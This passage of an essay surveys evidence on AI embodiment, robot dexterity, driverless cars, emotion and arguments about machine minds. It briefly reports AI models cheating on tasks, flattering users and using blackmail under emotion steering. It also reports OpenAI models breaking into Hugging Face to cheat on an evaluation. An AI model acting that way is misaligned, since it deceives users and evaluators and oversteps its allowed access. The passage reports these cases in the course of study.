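Someone who thought that bodies teach people things that words leave out would predict this pattern. But GPT-4, which had no more of a body than the other models, passed all six of the sensory and motor tests that any model passed. Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results may be poor because motor concepts depend more on having a body, or because people write about their movements less often. If the second explanation is right, the poor results come from a lack of data rather than the lack of a body.

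GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, unlike its predecessor, GPT-3.5. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found that GPT-4's ratings of how far people experience a thing by sight had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, up from 0.27 for GPT-3.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the words exactly as people did. In the published version, GPT-4 improved most on the features that people associate with vision. Google's image-trained Gemini showed a weaker form of the same pattern when compared with the older, text-only PaLM.

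GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so comparing the two can't establish that even one artificial sense makes a model's concepts more human. Later results are also mixed. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that also accepts images, and found a correlation of −0.08 on the visual ratings. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) reports that studies comparing models with human brain activity conflict too, with some favouring models trained on images and others favouring models trained on text alone.

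Wu and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings of about 2,400 words. On English words, the model's agreement with people about which words have similar sensory and motor profiles rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings also raised it, to 0.58, so the model was not just memorising English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but they improved the model's agreement with people on movement too. The model made these gains without a camera or limbs, but training on similar material in question-and-answer form barely helped it produce ratings. It may have learned how to do a particular rating task more than what the experiences are like.

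*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) makes the related point that a model that answers poorly may still have a better internal representation. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found a large difference between what models can report and what they mention unasked. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into four categories, including bodily experience, emotion and association with other words, and checked whether models and people used each category for the same nouns.

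The best model correlated with people at about 0.38, while two groups of people would be expected to correlate with each other at about 0.97. Models mentioned emotions and inner states too rarely and relied too much on word association. Larger models were not reliably better, and training on images did not bring models up to the human level. But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models directly how strongly a word relates to things like touch and emotion, the best one scored 0.76 against a human ceiling of 0.87.

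Dreyfus might have welcomed this result, because what comes to mind unasked is close to what he meant by relevance. But the experiment measures how closely models resemble people, not how well they reason about justice, and a model could judge contracts well while listing different associations. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant also seems to contribute to the gap, since models without it were moderately closer to people, and lacking a body does not explain that part of the difference.

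### Learning from action

If some things can be learned through a body but not from text, a system that learns words by acting should organise them differently from one that learns by reading. Milano and Nolfi (2026) tested this in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* with a simulated agent in a small grid of coloured balls, boxes and keys. The agent learned to follow 108 instructions, such as "pick up the blue key", by imitating a program that could already follow them. It began with no information about how the words were related, so everything it learned about them came from using them to guide its actions.

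For each instruction, Milano and Nolfi then found the 15 others that the agent represented most similarly. About 70% of these were also among the 15 nearest in text-trained models such as Llama, compared with about 13% expected by chance. They conclude that language and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning.

The paper's figures suggest that the agent and the text models share only a coarse structure. The overlap was about 5% for the nearest instruction, 25% for the nearest five and 47% for the nearest ten, rising almost in proportion to the number of neighbours. That would happen if the agent and the text models sorted the instructions into the same broad groups of about twenty but arranged the instructions within each group differently. With so few words and only six possible actions, broad groups may be most of what there is to learn. The experiment is evidence that, in a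 very simple world, text captures the broad structure of what an agent learns by acting.

Real movement contains more detail. In *Lost in Reconstruction*, Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026) used 27,271 recordings of a robot arm that people steered by remote control to do things like close drawers and fold cloth. Each recording came with a written instruction. They trained one program to guess the instruction's verb from the arm's movements, another to guess it from pictures of the scene before and after, and a third to guess it from both.

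They measured the results in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning how a fair coin landed. The pictures supplied 0.282 bits that the movements did not, and the movements supplied 0.059 bits that the pictures did not. About two-thirds of this extra information concerned the verbs "move" and "put", which can leave a scene looking much the same. The movements added nothing for "fold", because the sight of the folded cloth was enough to identify the verb.

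Movement contributes little, but it matters when a machine has to act. Robot systems often compress movements into a limited set of symbols, and Li and colleagues found that the usual methods lose some of the information about verbs. When they changed one of these methods to preserve that information, the average success rate on simulated robot tasks rose from 42.7% to 71.9%. The people steering the robot arm had supplied the information through their skill, and the system could learn it from the recordings.

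## Physical skill as a test: hands, robots and cars

Even the improved robot system failed at more than a quarter of its simulated tasks, in the same year that other AI systems found weaknesses in cryptography that experts had missed. Moravec described this kind of mismatch in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, writing that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving was difficult or impossible. Researchers call this tendency for computers to find easy what people find hard, and the reverse, Moravec's paradox.

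### Why easy things might be hard

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec recalls that computers in the early 1970s were much better at reasoning than at physical tasks. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year college students. Groups at MIT and Stanford had connected cameras and robot arms to their computers, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec thought this was much worse than a six-month-old child would do.

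His explanation was that animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine those abilities. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Human eyesight is therefore a much better design than human arithmetic, and harder for engineers to match. People misjudge the difficulty because the older skills work unconsciously and feel effortless.

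Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that a skill's age alone cannot explain why it is hard to automate. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds that improving at the skill must also have brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. An animal gains little from communicating well if others communicate badly, but one that sees and moves better benefits at once.

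Moravec also wrote that the brain encodes a billion years of experience of the world. The human genome is too small for that to be literally true, since it holds less than a gigabyte of information, while Erdil estimates that the brain's connections hold about 100,000 gigabytes. Evolution must instead have improved the sense organs, the layout of the brain and the way it learns. Engineers who found an equally good learning method for machines could catch up without repeating the billion years.

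In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the paradox, objecting that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Playing noughts and crosses is easy for both people and computers, and predicting share prices is hard for both. Researchers seldom discuss such tasks, because the easy ones are dull and the hard ones seem hopeless. That leaves the tasks on which people and computers differ, so difficulty for people and difficulty for computers are bound to look like opposites. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* attributes the same effect to memory, since surprising cases are easier to recall.

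This makes the paradox a poor general rule for predicting what AI will do next, but the gap between proving theorems and handling blocks still exists. Narayanan also warns against assuming that the gap will last. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning improved it dramatically, mostly with ideas from the 1980s. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough.

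Erdil's version produced a testable forecast. In December 2024, he expected AI to automate software engineering and the reasoning parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Two years later, AI writes most of the approved code at Anthropic, and people still do the plumbing.

### Robots without a model of the world

Rodney Brooks drew a more radical conclusion from the pace of evolution. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that reasoning and language must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available", because sensing and moving had taken most of evolutionary time to develop. He therefore wanted to build machines that could cope with an ordinary room before attempting anything like chess.

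Most robots of the early 1980s worked in a fixed order that *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) calls sense-plan-act. One part of the program turned sensor readings into a model of the world, another used the model to make a plan, and a third carried it out. Planning was slow, so the room might have changed by the time the robot moved. Brooks removed the central model. "The world is its own best model," he wrote, meaning that a robot can look again instead of consulting a stored description.

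In his design, called the subsumption architecture, each layer of the program connects sensors to motors. His first robot, Allen, had three layers:

1. **Avoid.** The robot treats every sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, with a strength proportional to 1/d², where d is the distance. An obstacle one metre away pushes four times as hard as one two metres away. The robot moves in the direction of the combined push, and it stops if something is right in front of it.
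2. **Wander.** About every ten seconds the robot picks a random direction and adds it to the pushes.
3. **Explore.** The robot looks for a distant place and heads for it, overriding the random direction.

A higher layer can replace a signal from a lower one, but the lower layers keep running, so the robot Allen still avoided people while it explored. This design let Brooks and his students add an ability without changing the parts that already worked.

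Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram, walked over rough ground in this way, with no central program coordinating its legs. Another robot, Toto, could even make a map. Whenever it recognised a new landmark, an unused piece of its control network came to represent it and formed links to the pieces representing neighbouring landmarks.

The most ambitious robot, Herbert, wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans. Its parts did not send each other messages. The arm began to search when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers. If a person handed Herbert a can, it would therefore take the can away as if it had found it on its own.

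The programme stalled with Herbert. Gat writes that there is no record of Herbert completing a can-collecting task flawlessly, and that no later robot with this design matched its abilities. Higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low layer could force engineers to redesign everything above it. A robot without memory also stops responding to a wall as soon as its sonar fails to detect it. Brooks himself had listed coordinating more than a dozen or so behaviours as an unsolved problem.

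Other engineers kept the fast reactions but brought back memory and planning. In the three-layer designs that became standard in the 1990s, one layer reacts, a second uses memories of recent events to choose the next action, and a third plans ahead. Gat developed one of these rival designs, and the small robots he praises for their reliability had easier jobs than Herbert. Even so, the return of planning is good evidence that reactions alone are not enough for complicated tasks.

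Brooks's broader prediction, that reasoning would come fairly easily after movement, has not come true either. AI became fluent in language without first learning to move and act in a room, a result he later called "head spinning".

### Hands that cannot feel

Brooks went on to sell thousands of factory robots, and he now works at a company that makes wheeled robots for warehouses. In September 2025, Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, criticised companies such as Figure and Tesla, which plan to sell humanoid robots that can take over manual jobs without any change to the workplace. Such robots would need hands about as good as a person's. Both companies were relying on video of people doing everyday tasks to train them. Brooks competes with humanoid makers for investors' money, but his argument can be judged on its merits:

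1. Human dexterity depends on touch and force as well as sight.
2. Video records neither touch nor force.
3. Machine learning has succeeded when engineers gave it data that already held the information people need for the task.
4. Robots that learn from video alone will therefore not become as dexterous as people.

There is good evidence that touch matters. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others detect the skin stretching. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles. A video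 of her hand would show where her fingers were but not how hard they pressed.

Brooks supports his claim about data by pointing to speech recognition and language models. Telephone engineers had spent decades finding out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and writing preserves language for distant readers. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back to someone else.

But language models are also a problem for Brooks, because they became fluent without the grounding that many researchers had expected them to need. A reader of the essay suggested that enough video might make up for missing touch in the same way, though the same reader noted that the internet has less data on skilled hand movements than it has text.

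The match experiment is also limited because it tested someone who had suddenly lost a sense she had always relied on, not a learner who had never had it. Another reader mentioned a woman born without touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and falls well short of what factory work or nursing requires. He added that nobody could pick the right object out of a bag's inside pocket without touch. His reply is a strong argument against companies' promises to replace every manual worker, but it doesn't rule out robots that do a limited set of jobs.

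Brooks objects to training robot hands with ordinary cameras alone, but he does not claim that machines can never have good hands. He praises a group at MIT whose volunteers wear a glove fitted with a robot hand that copies their finger movements and records what it touches. If researchers can collect enough data like this, the lack of touch will delay dexterous robots rather than rule them out. In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks predicts that the hands of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

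### Why a bigger robot is more dangerous

Walking robots have a separate problem with safety. People store energy in their tendons and walk with a springy step, but today's humanoids are stiff and use powerful motors to keep their balance. If a robot falls anyway, the energy from its motors can swing a metal leg into someone nearby.

A robot's danger to people nearby grows quickly with its size. If its length, width and depth all increase by a factor s, its mass increases by s³. Its kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is mass and v is speed, so at the same speed the energy also increases by s³. A robot 1.5 times as tall hits with about 3.4 times the energy, and one twice as tall with eight times. A half-size robot that seems harmless therefore does not show that a full-size one is safe, and Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size robot while it walks.

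Some companies are making lighter humanoids, but a light robot cannot support an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs proposed for humanoids. Companies can also keep robots and workers apart. A commenter who seemed to speak for Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, told Brooks that this was an accepted practice. The commenter added that 24 months, or until about September 2027, was a conservative estimate for making a robot safe enough to work among people in industry. Brooks, who was once too close to a Digit when it fell, doubted that it would happen that soon.

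### What trained robots can do

The companies base their case on the humanoid's shape and viewpoint, which are roughly the same as a person's. Figure argues that this similarity lets it transfer skills directly from everyday video, without expensive demonstrations or carefully arranged test rooms.

Robots that learn from demonstrations can already do tasks that older methods could not handle. In the usual procedure, as Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson describes it, a person steers a robot through a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds, repeats it hundreds of times, and trains a neural network to imitate the recordings. Robots have learned this way to fold towels and T-shirts, which is difficult because crumpled cloth can take countless shapes. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. It also reported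 that letting the robots learn from their own attempts had roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks.

These tasks suit current robots. Holson estimates from videos that the robots are accurate to between one and three centimetres, enough for a towel but not for a shirt button. He has proposed harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out and fastening a button, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. A robot that learned from video and passed a wide range of such tests in unfamiliar homes would prove Brooks wrong. In January 2026 he wrote that humanoid makers still had people steer the robots in all in-person demonstrations of handling objects, and that they planned to use remote operators for robots in customers' homes too.

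### Driverless cars as a worked timeline

Driving requires perception and quick reactions, but a self-driving car needs no fingers and controls little besides steering, speed and braking. Driving is therefore an easier test of physical skill than housework, and it has a longer record of promises with specific target dates.

In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, three years after Brin's deadline and only around Phoenix. Tesla did not start its robotaxi service until 2025, and its cars had a human safety operator in the front passenger seat. General Motors suspended its service, Cruise, in 2023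 because a car had dragged an injured pedestrian along the road, and closed it in December 2024.

Waymo has since grown quickly. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Later that month it expanded its coverage in Nashville, Orlando and three parts of California (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By then its cars had driven more than 300 million miles by themselves (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*).

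Waymo keeps the size of its fleets secret (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), but it has to report to California's regulator. The table uses figures from Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, published in November. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes he gives.

| Waymo in California, 2026 | April–June | July–September |
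|---|---|---|
| Rides | About 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | About 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Miles without a passenger | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Collisions | 291 | 201 |
| Collisions per million miles | About 10 | 6.0 |
| Remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Rides fell slightly over the quarter, partly because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, but the September total of 1,528,823 was a record, 50% higher than a year earlier. The collision rate was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published such data. Narayanan thinks self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers. The Californian figures do not show whether he is right, because they include every contact, however minor, and human drivers seldom report a scraped bumper.

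Driverless cars still need human help. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times between July and September, about four times per 100 rides, and the rate per mile did not improve. Brooks expects this rate to decide whether driverless taxis can make a profit. Joshua Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the same quarter.

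On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many Waymo cars to ask for human help at once. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked for confirmation that the replies came late and waiting cars blocked junctions.

Brin correctly predicted that the public would get driverless rides, though he got the date wrong. It was a worse mistake to take the missed deadlines as proof that the technology would never work. Robot hands could follow a similar course, with long delays and then useful service in favourable places with people ready to help. But hands have far more movements to control than a car does, so the delay for cars is a poor guide to the delay for hands.

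### Which forecasts depend on hands

Brooks's prediction for 2036 conflicts with Kurzweil's for 2029, at least if Kurzweil's requires AI to do everything any human being can do. Poor robot hands would also delay the milestone in Grace's survey of researchers, which covers every task that people do. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 depends much less on robot hands, because AI researchers do most of their work on computers, and a robot's trouble with buttons is not evidence that software will stop improving at mathematics or programming.

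Some research does require manual work. Biologists grow cells and operate on animals, chemists set up reactions, and physicists build and repair their instruments. AI research itself depends on people who build data centres and replace broken equipment. Good's loop could run for a while on existing computers, but expanding the supply of chips and electricity would require physical work.

Laboratories do not always need humanlike hands, since a special-purpose machine can measure out liquids all day. People can also do the handling while an AI chooses the experiments, but the time this takes still limits the speed of research. If half the time on a project is spent at the laboratory bench, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would only double the pace, unless it found a way to do fewer experiments.

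## Emotion, need and caring

Some critics think machines are limited less by clumsiness than by not caring about anything. Better hands would let machines do more jobs, but would not give them a reason to want any job done. These critics argue that people think well because they have emotions and care how things turn out, so a machine that cares about nothing can never be truly intelligent.

In this argument, "emotion" can mean a signal that guides action, a feeling, or having something at stake. A man who smells smoke at night and becomes afraid has all three, because his fear gets him out of bed, it feels unpleasant, and he could die. A machine without the guiding signal would make bad decisions, and people would notice this in its work. If a machine lacked feelings, its work might never show it. A machine with nothing at stake might do excellent work for other people but would have no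 purposes of its own.

### The Iowa gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio made the best-known scientific case that good decisions depend on emotion. He studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain above the eyes. They did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous choices about money, friends and family.

In his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*, Damasio explained this with the somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the brain links that kind of situation to the body's reaction, such as a tight stomach. In a similar situation later, the reaction comes back as a gut feeling and steers the person away, sometimes before he is aware of it. *Unconscious knowledge* describes an "as-if body loop", in which the brain can trigger the same disposition without a bodily reaction.

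Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game. Players draw 100 cards from four decks and try to win as much play money as they can. Nobody tells them how long the game lasts or how the decks differ. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the first ten cards of each deck, which add up as follows.

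| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players started with the high-paying decks, A and B, but gradually moved to C and D, while the patients kept choosing A and B. The Iowa group also measured small changes in how much the players sweated. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) reports that healthy players began to sweat more ahead of risky choices, and to choose well, before they could say which strategy worked. The patients never developed this reaction and went on choosing badly even after they knew the right strategy. The group concluded that knowledge may not be enough for good decisions without unconscious signals.

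Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than they had said. The Iowa group had asked only what players knew and felt about the game. Maia and McClelland stopped 20 students after the first 20 cards, and after every ten cards from then on, to ask for a rating of each deck and estimates of its wins and losses. From the answers they worked out how much each student should expect to gain per card:

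expected gain = win − (losses per ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss.

A student who said that deck B paid $100 a card but cost $1,250 once in every ten cards should expect to lose $25 per card (100 − 0.1 × 1,250 = −25). Nearly every student who chose well could also say which decks were best and justify the answer with figures. Students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it.

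The other evidence was open to question too. In one version of the game, the good decks had the bigger wins and losses, and healthy players then sweated more before choosing the good decks. Their sweat may have been a response to uncertainty rather than a warning. Deck B looks excellent at first because it wins on every card until about the ninth. When the researchers Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients played about as well as healthy people. The patients' real difficulty may be in giving up a habit that used to win them money.

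Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, pointed out that Maia and McClelland had not tested patients or measured skin responses. They also argued that people often fail to act on what they know, and that the somatic marker hypothesis concerns what happens between knowing and acting. Maia and McClelland had claimed only that the evidence did not require the hypothesis, not that they had proved it wrong.

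Chiu and colleagues reanalysed the students' choices and found that neither unconscious emotion nor conscious knowledge had made them very far-sighted. On average, students chose the good decks 59 to 64 times out of 100, compared with 50 expected by chance. They seemed to like frequent wins, since they drew from deck B between 22 and 27 times on average but from deck A only about 14 times, although both decks lose the same amount.

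The hypothesis remains open, but even if it is true, it does little to show that machines cannot decide well. A somatic marker helps because it sums up past results and influences the next choice, and a simple program can do the same without a bodily response by keeping a running average for each deck. After ten cards from each, its averages would be −$25 for A and B and +$25 for C and D. If it drew only from C and D after that, it would take 80 of its 100 cards from the good decks. The game makes this easy because every card shows its value in dollars, whereas in most of life somebody or something has to determine what counts as a win.

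### Emotion patterns in a language model

Language models already contain signals that affect their choices somewhat as emotions affect people's. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for these signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions, which left a pattern specific to that emotion.

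The patterns reflect meaning as well as wording. For example, the researchers wrote a message in which a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, then varied only the dose. The emotion patterns changed in strength as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

To test whether the patterns affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They then gave each activity an Elo rating, as used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" pattern to the model's internal activity as it processed an option's description raised that option's rating by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain would raise an option's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77%. Such patterns also affected how often the model cheated on tasks, flattered users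 or used blackmail.

A model probably acquires these patterns from human writing. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model can predict the next word better if it can tell them apart. It then draws on the same knowledge when it acts as an assistant.

This is good evidence that a machine can have emotion in the sense of a steering signal, but the researchers stress that it is not evidence of feeling. They note that the same method could find patterns for hunger or soreness, which a model without a body has no obvious way to experience. They also found no sign of a lasting mood in the model's activity. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, although the model can use earlier parts of a conversation.

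### No self, no Singularity

A critic can accept all this and reply that the model still has nobody inside it to care about anything. The communication scholar Adriana Braga and the physicist Robert Logan build a case against the Singularity on this point. Braga and Logan (2017), in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, reason roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence depends on having purposes, along with the curiosity, imagination, values and judgement that go with them.
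2. Only something with a sense of self can have a purpose.
3. Computers have no sense of self.
4. Therefore no computer can have the intelligence of a human being.
5. Therefore computers will never be more intelligent than people, and there will be no Singularity.

Braga and Logan take the link between self and intelligence from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who defines information in his book *Incomplete Nature* as "about something for something toward some end". By this definition, a temperature reading is information for a person deciding whether to wear a coat, but not for the thermometer. Braga and Logan make a similar point about Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They say it didn't know what its answers meant, didn't realise it had won and didn't celebrate.

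The weakness is their definition of "intelligence". They admit that their list of its ingredients, which includes joy, wisdom and humour, was "arrived at subjectively". A reviewer suggested that they were really defining a humane form of intelligence, which they accept may be true. They worry that AI enthusiasts will persuade people to expect less of human intelligence until machines can match it. That worry is reasonable, but it is about what people should value in one another, not what computers will be able to do.

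If having a self is part of the meaning of "intelligence", the fourth step is true by definition and predicts nothing. The fifth step then uses the word in a different sense, because Good's intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, whether or not it has a sense of humor. Braga and Logan also compare human and machine intelligence to apples and oranges, and say it makes no sense to call either one greater. If that is right, they can't also claim that human intelligence will always be greater.

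Lunceford, a communication scholar, agrees with them about emotion but not about the Singularity. In *Love, Emotion and the Singularity*, Lunceford (2018) uses romantic love to argue that emotion needs a body. Love involves hormones such as oxytocin as well as the brain, and early in a relationship each partner's hormone levels affect the other's. Kurzweil had compared falling in love to two machines pooling their resources, intelligence and memories, which Lunceford says sounds more like working for a corporation.

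Lunceford concludes that a singularity covering the full range of human emotion would have to be part organic and part machine, and would arrive slowly as people added technology to their bodies. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with their machines, but he claims that a purely artificial system will match human emotions, and Lunceford's argument counts against that claim. The argument doesn't rule out a machine that only has to be good at research, and Lunceford says there may be little reason for machines to have emotions at all.

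### New knowledge from machines

Braga and Logan also argue that computers are bound by logic, which can only restate what people already know, so a machine without imagination or curiosity cannot produce new knowledge. This claim does not depend on the definition of intelligence, and it can be tested against two mathematical results that AI systems helped produce in 2026.

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Four points form four such pairs when placed at the corners of a unit square, and five when placed at the corners of a diamond made of two equilateral triangles with unit sides. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026.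 The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*).

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns formulas that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. With a single number, if the graph of such a formula has the same nonzero slope everywhere, it is a straight line, so anyone can work backwards from the result to the original number. The conjecture was that something similar holds for any quantity of numbers. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that it fails for three or more numbers. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that checking the example is extremely quick but brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

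A defender of Braga and Logan could argue that a proof only restates the axioms, since every theorem is already implicit in them, but this would also mean that human mathematicians have never discovered anything by proof. Braga and Logan would not want to say that, because one of their examples of imagination is the invention of zero by Indian mathematicians.

They could also call mathematics a closed system with fixed rules, like the board game Go, which computers had already mastered when they wrote. The rules of proof are fixed, but they do not determine which of countless possible ideas to try. Tao's remark suggests that the Jacobian counterexample was not just the product of a long blind search.

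The two results therefore refute the claim that a machine cannot find new knowledge. Either discovery does not require a self, or the systems had one, contrary to what Braga and Logan believe, and the third step of the argument is false.

However, people chose both problems decades before AI solved them. Braga and Logan quote Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who thought that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. Posing a new question that mathematicians came to regard as important would be better evidence of a machine's curiosity. The proofs also don't show that any of these systems felt satisfaction or cared whether its answer was true.

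### Having something to lose

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger gives a better reason than Braga and Logan do for thinking that only living things have purposes. He argues that an organism has goals of its own because it continually makes itself. A cell uses food to build proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the conditions inside the cell are right, and the cell maintains those conditions with a membrane made of the same fats and proteins. Each part of the process depends on the others, and if the process stops for long, the cell dies. Staying alive is therefore a goal the cell has without anyone assigning it.

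A program, by contrast, can sit unused on a disk for years and then run exactly as before. It does nothing to keep itself in existence, and its goals come from the people who built or use it. Jaeger defines general intelligence to include setting one's own goals, having common sense and coping with badly defined problems. He concludes that today's methods will not produce AGI and predicts that if anyone ever creates it, it will come from a biology laboratory.

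Jaeger accepts that algorithms beat people at many well-defined tasks, including intricate mathematical proofs, so the results of 2026 don't contradict his position. His view that machines can't handle badly defined problems is easier to test, and the models' poor judgement in Epoch AI's trial on real research gives it some support. But this weakness in current systems doesn't show that only a living thing could overcome it.

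We also can't predict much about how well a system can pursue a goal from where the goal came from. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, people had set the evaluation, but the models found their own way to a better score. Jaeger could say that the models were still serving a purpose imposed from outside. That may be true, but a machine whose goals come from people can still act in ways nobody intended, and it can still do the research that Good's loop requires.

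In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth uses similar biology to argue that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its present course, because consciousness probably depends on life. He defines intelligence by what a system does, and consciousness by whether being that system feels like anything.

Seth starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Some of these signals come from inside the body. The brain predicts things like blood pressure mainly to keep them within safe limits, and Seth thinks emotions are how this regulation feels, which would explain why they are pleasant or unpleasant. Regulation extends to single cells, which must constantly maintain themselves. Seth therefore argues that living things, unlike computers, have something at stake.

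Seth also argues that simulating a process is not the same as carrying it out. A computer that simulates a storm does not get wet, so one that simulated a brain might not feel anything. The difference matters less for intelligence. Seth is willing to call a machine intelligent if it reproduces closely enough what an intelligent system does, although he suspects that some biological forms of intelligence may be hard to simulate. His argument therefore allows for superhuman machines that feel nothing.

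### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on its material. They answer the storm example by saying that a simulated storm is not wet, but a simulated calculator really does add, as the discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* points out. The dispute is then about whether feeling is more like rain or addition, and the examples cannot settle that.

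In a well-known thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the cells did. Her behaviour never changes, and she still says that she feels fine. Functionalists conclude that her feelings would survive, because it would be strange if they faded without her noticing.

Seth's biology suggests that brain cells may sometimes fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, so their signals would be part of how they stay alive. A chip that responded exactly as a cell does might therefore have to be almost a living cell itself. This makes the experiment harder to do, but it does not show that a less exact replacement would remove feeling.

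Other critics question whether consciousness requires life. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and argues that it is very unlikely anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. These objections weaken the case against conscious machines, but they do not show that any existing machine is conscious.

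### Building a machine with needs

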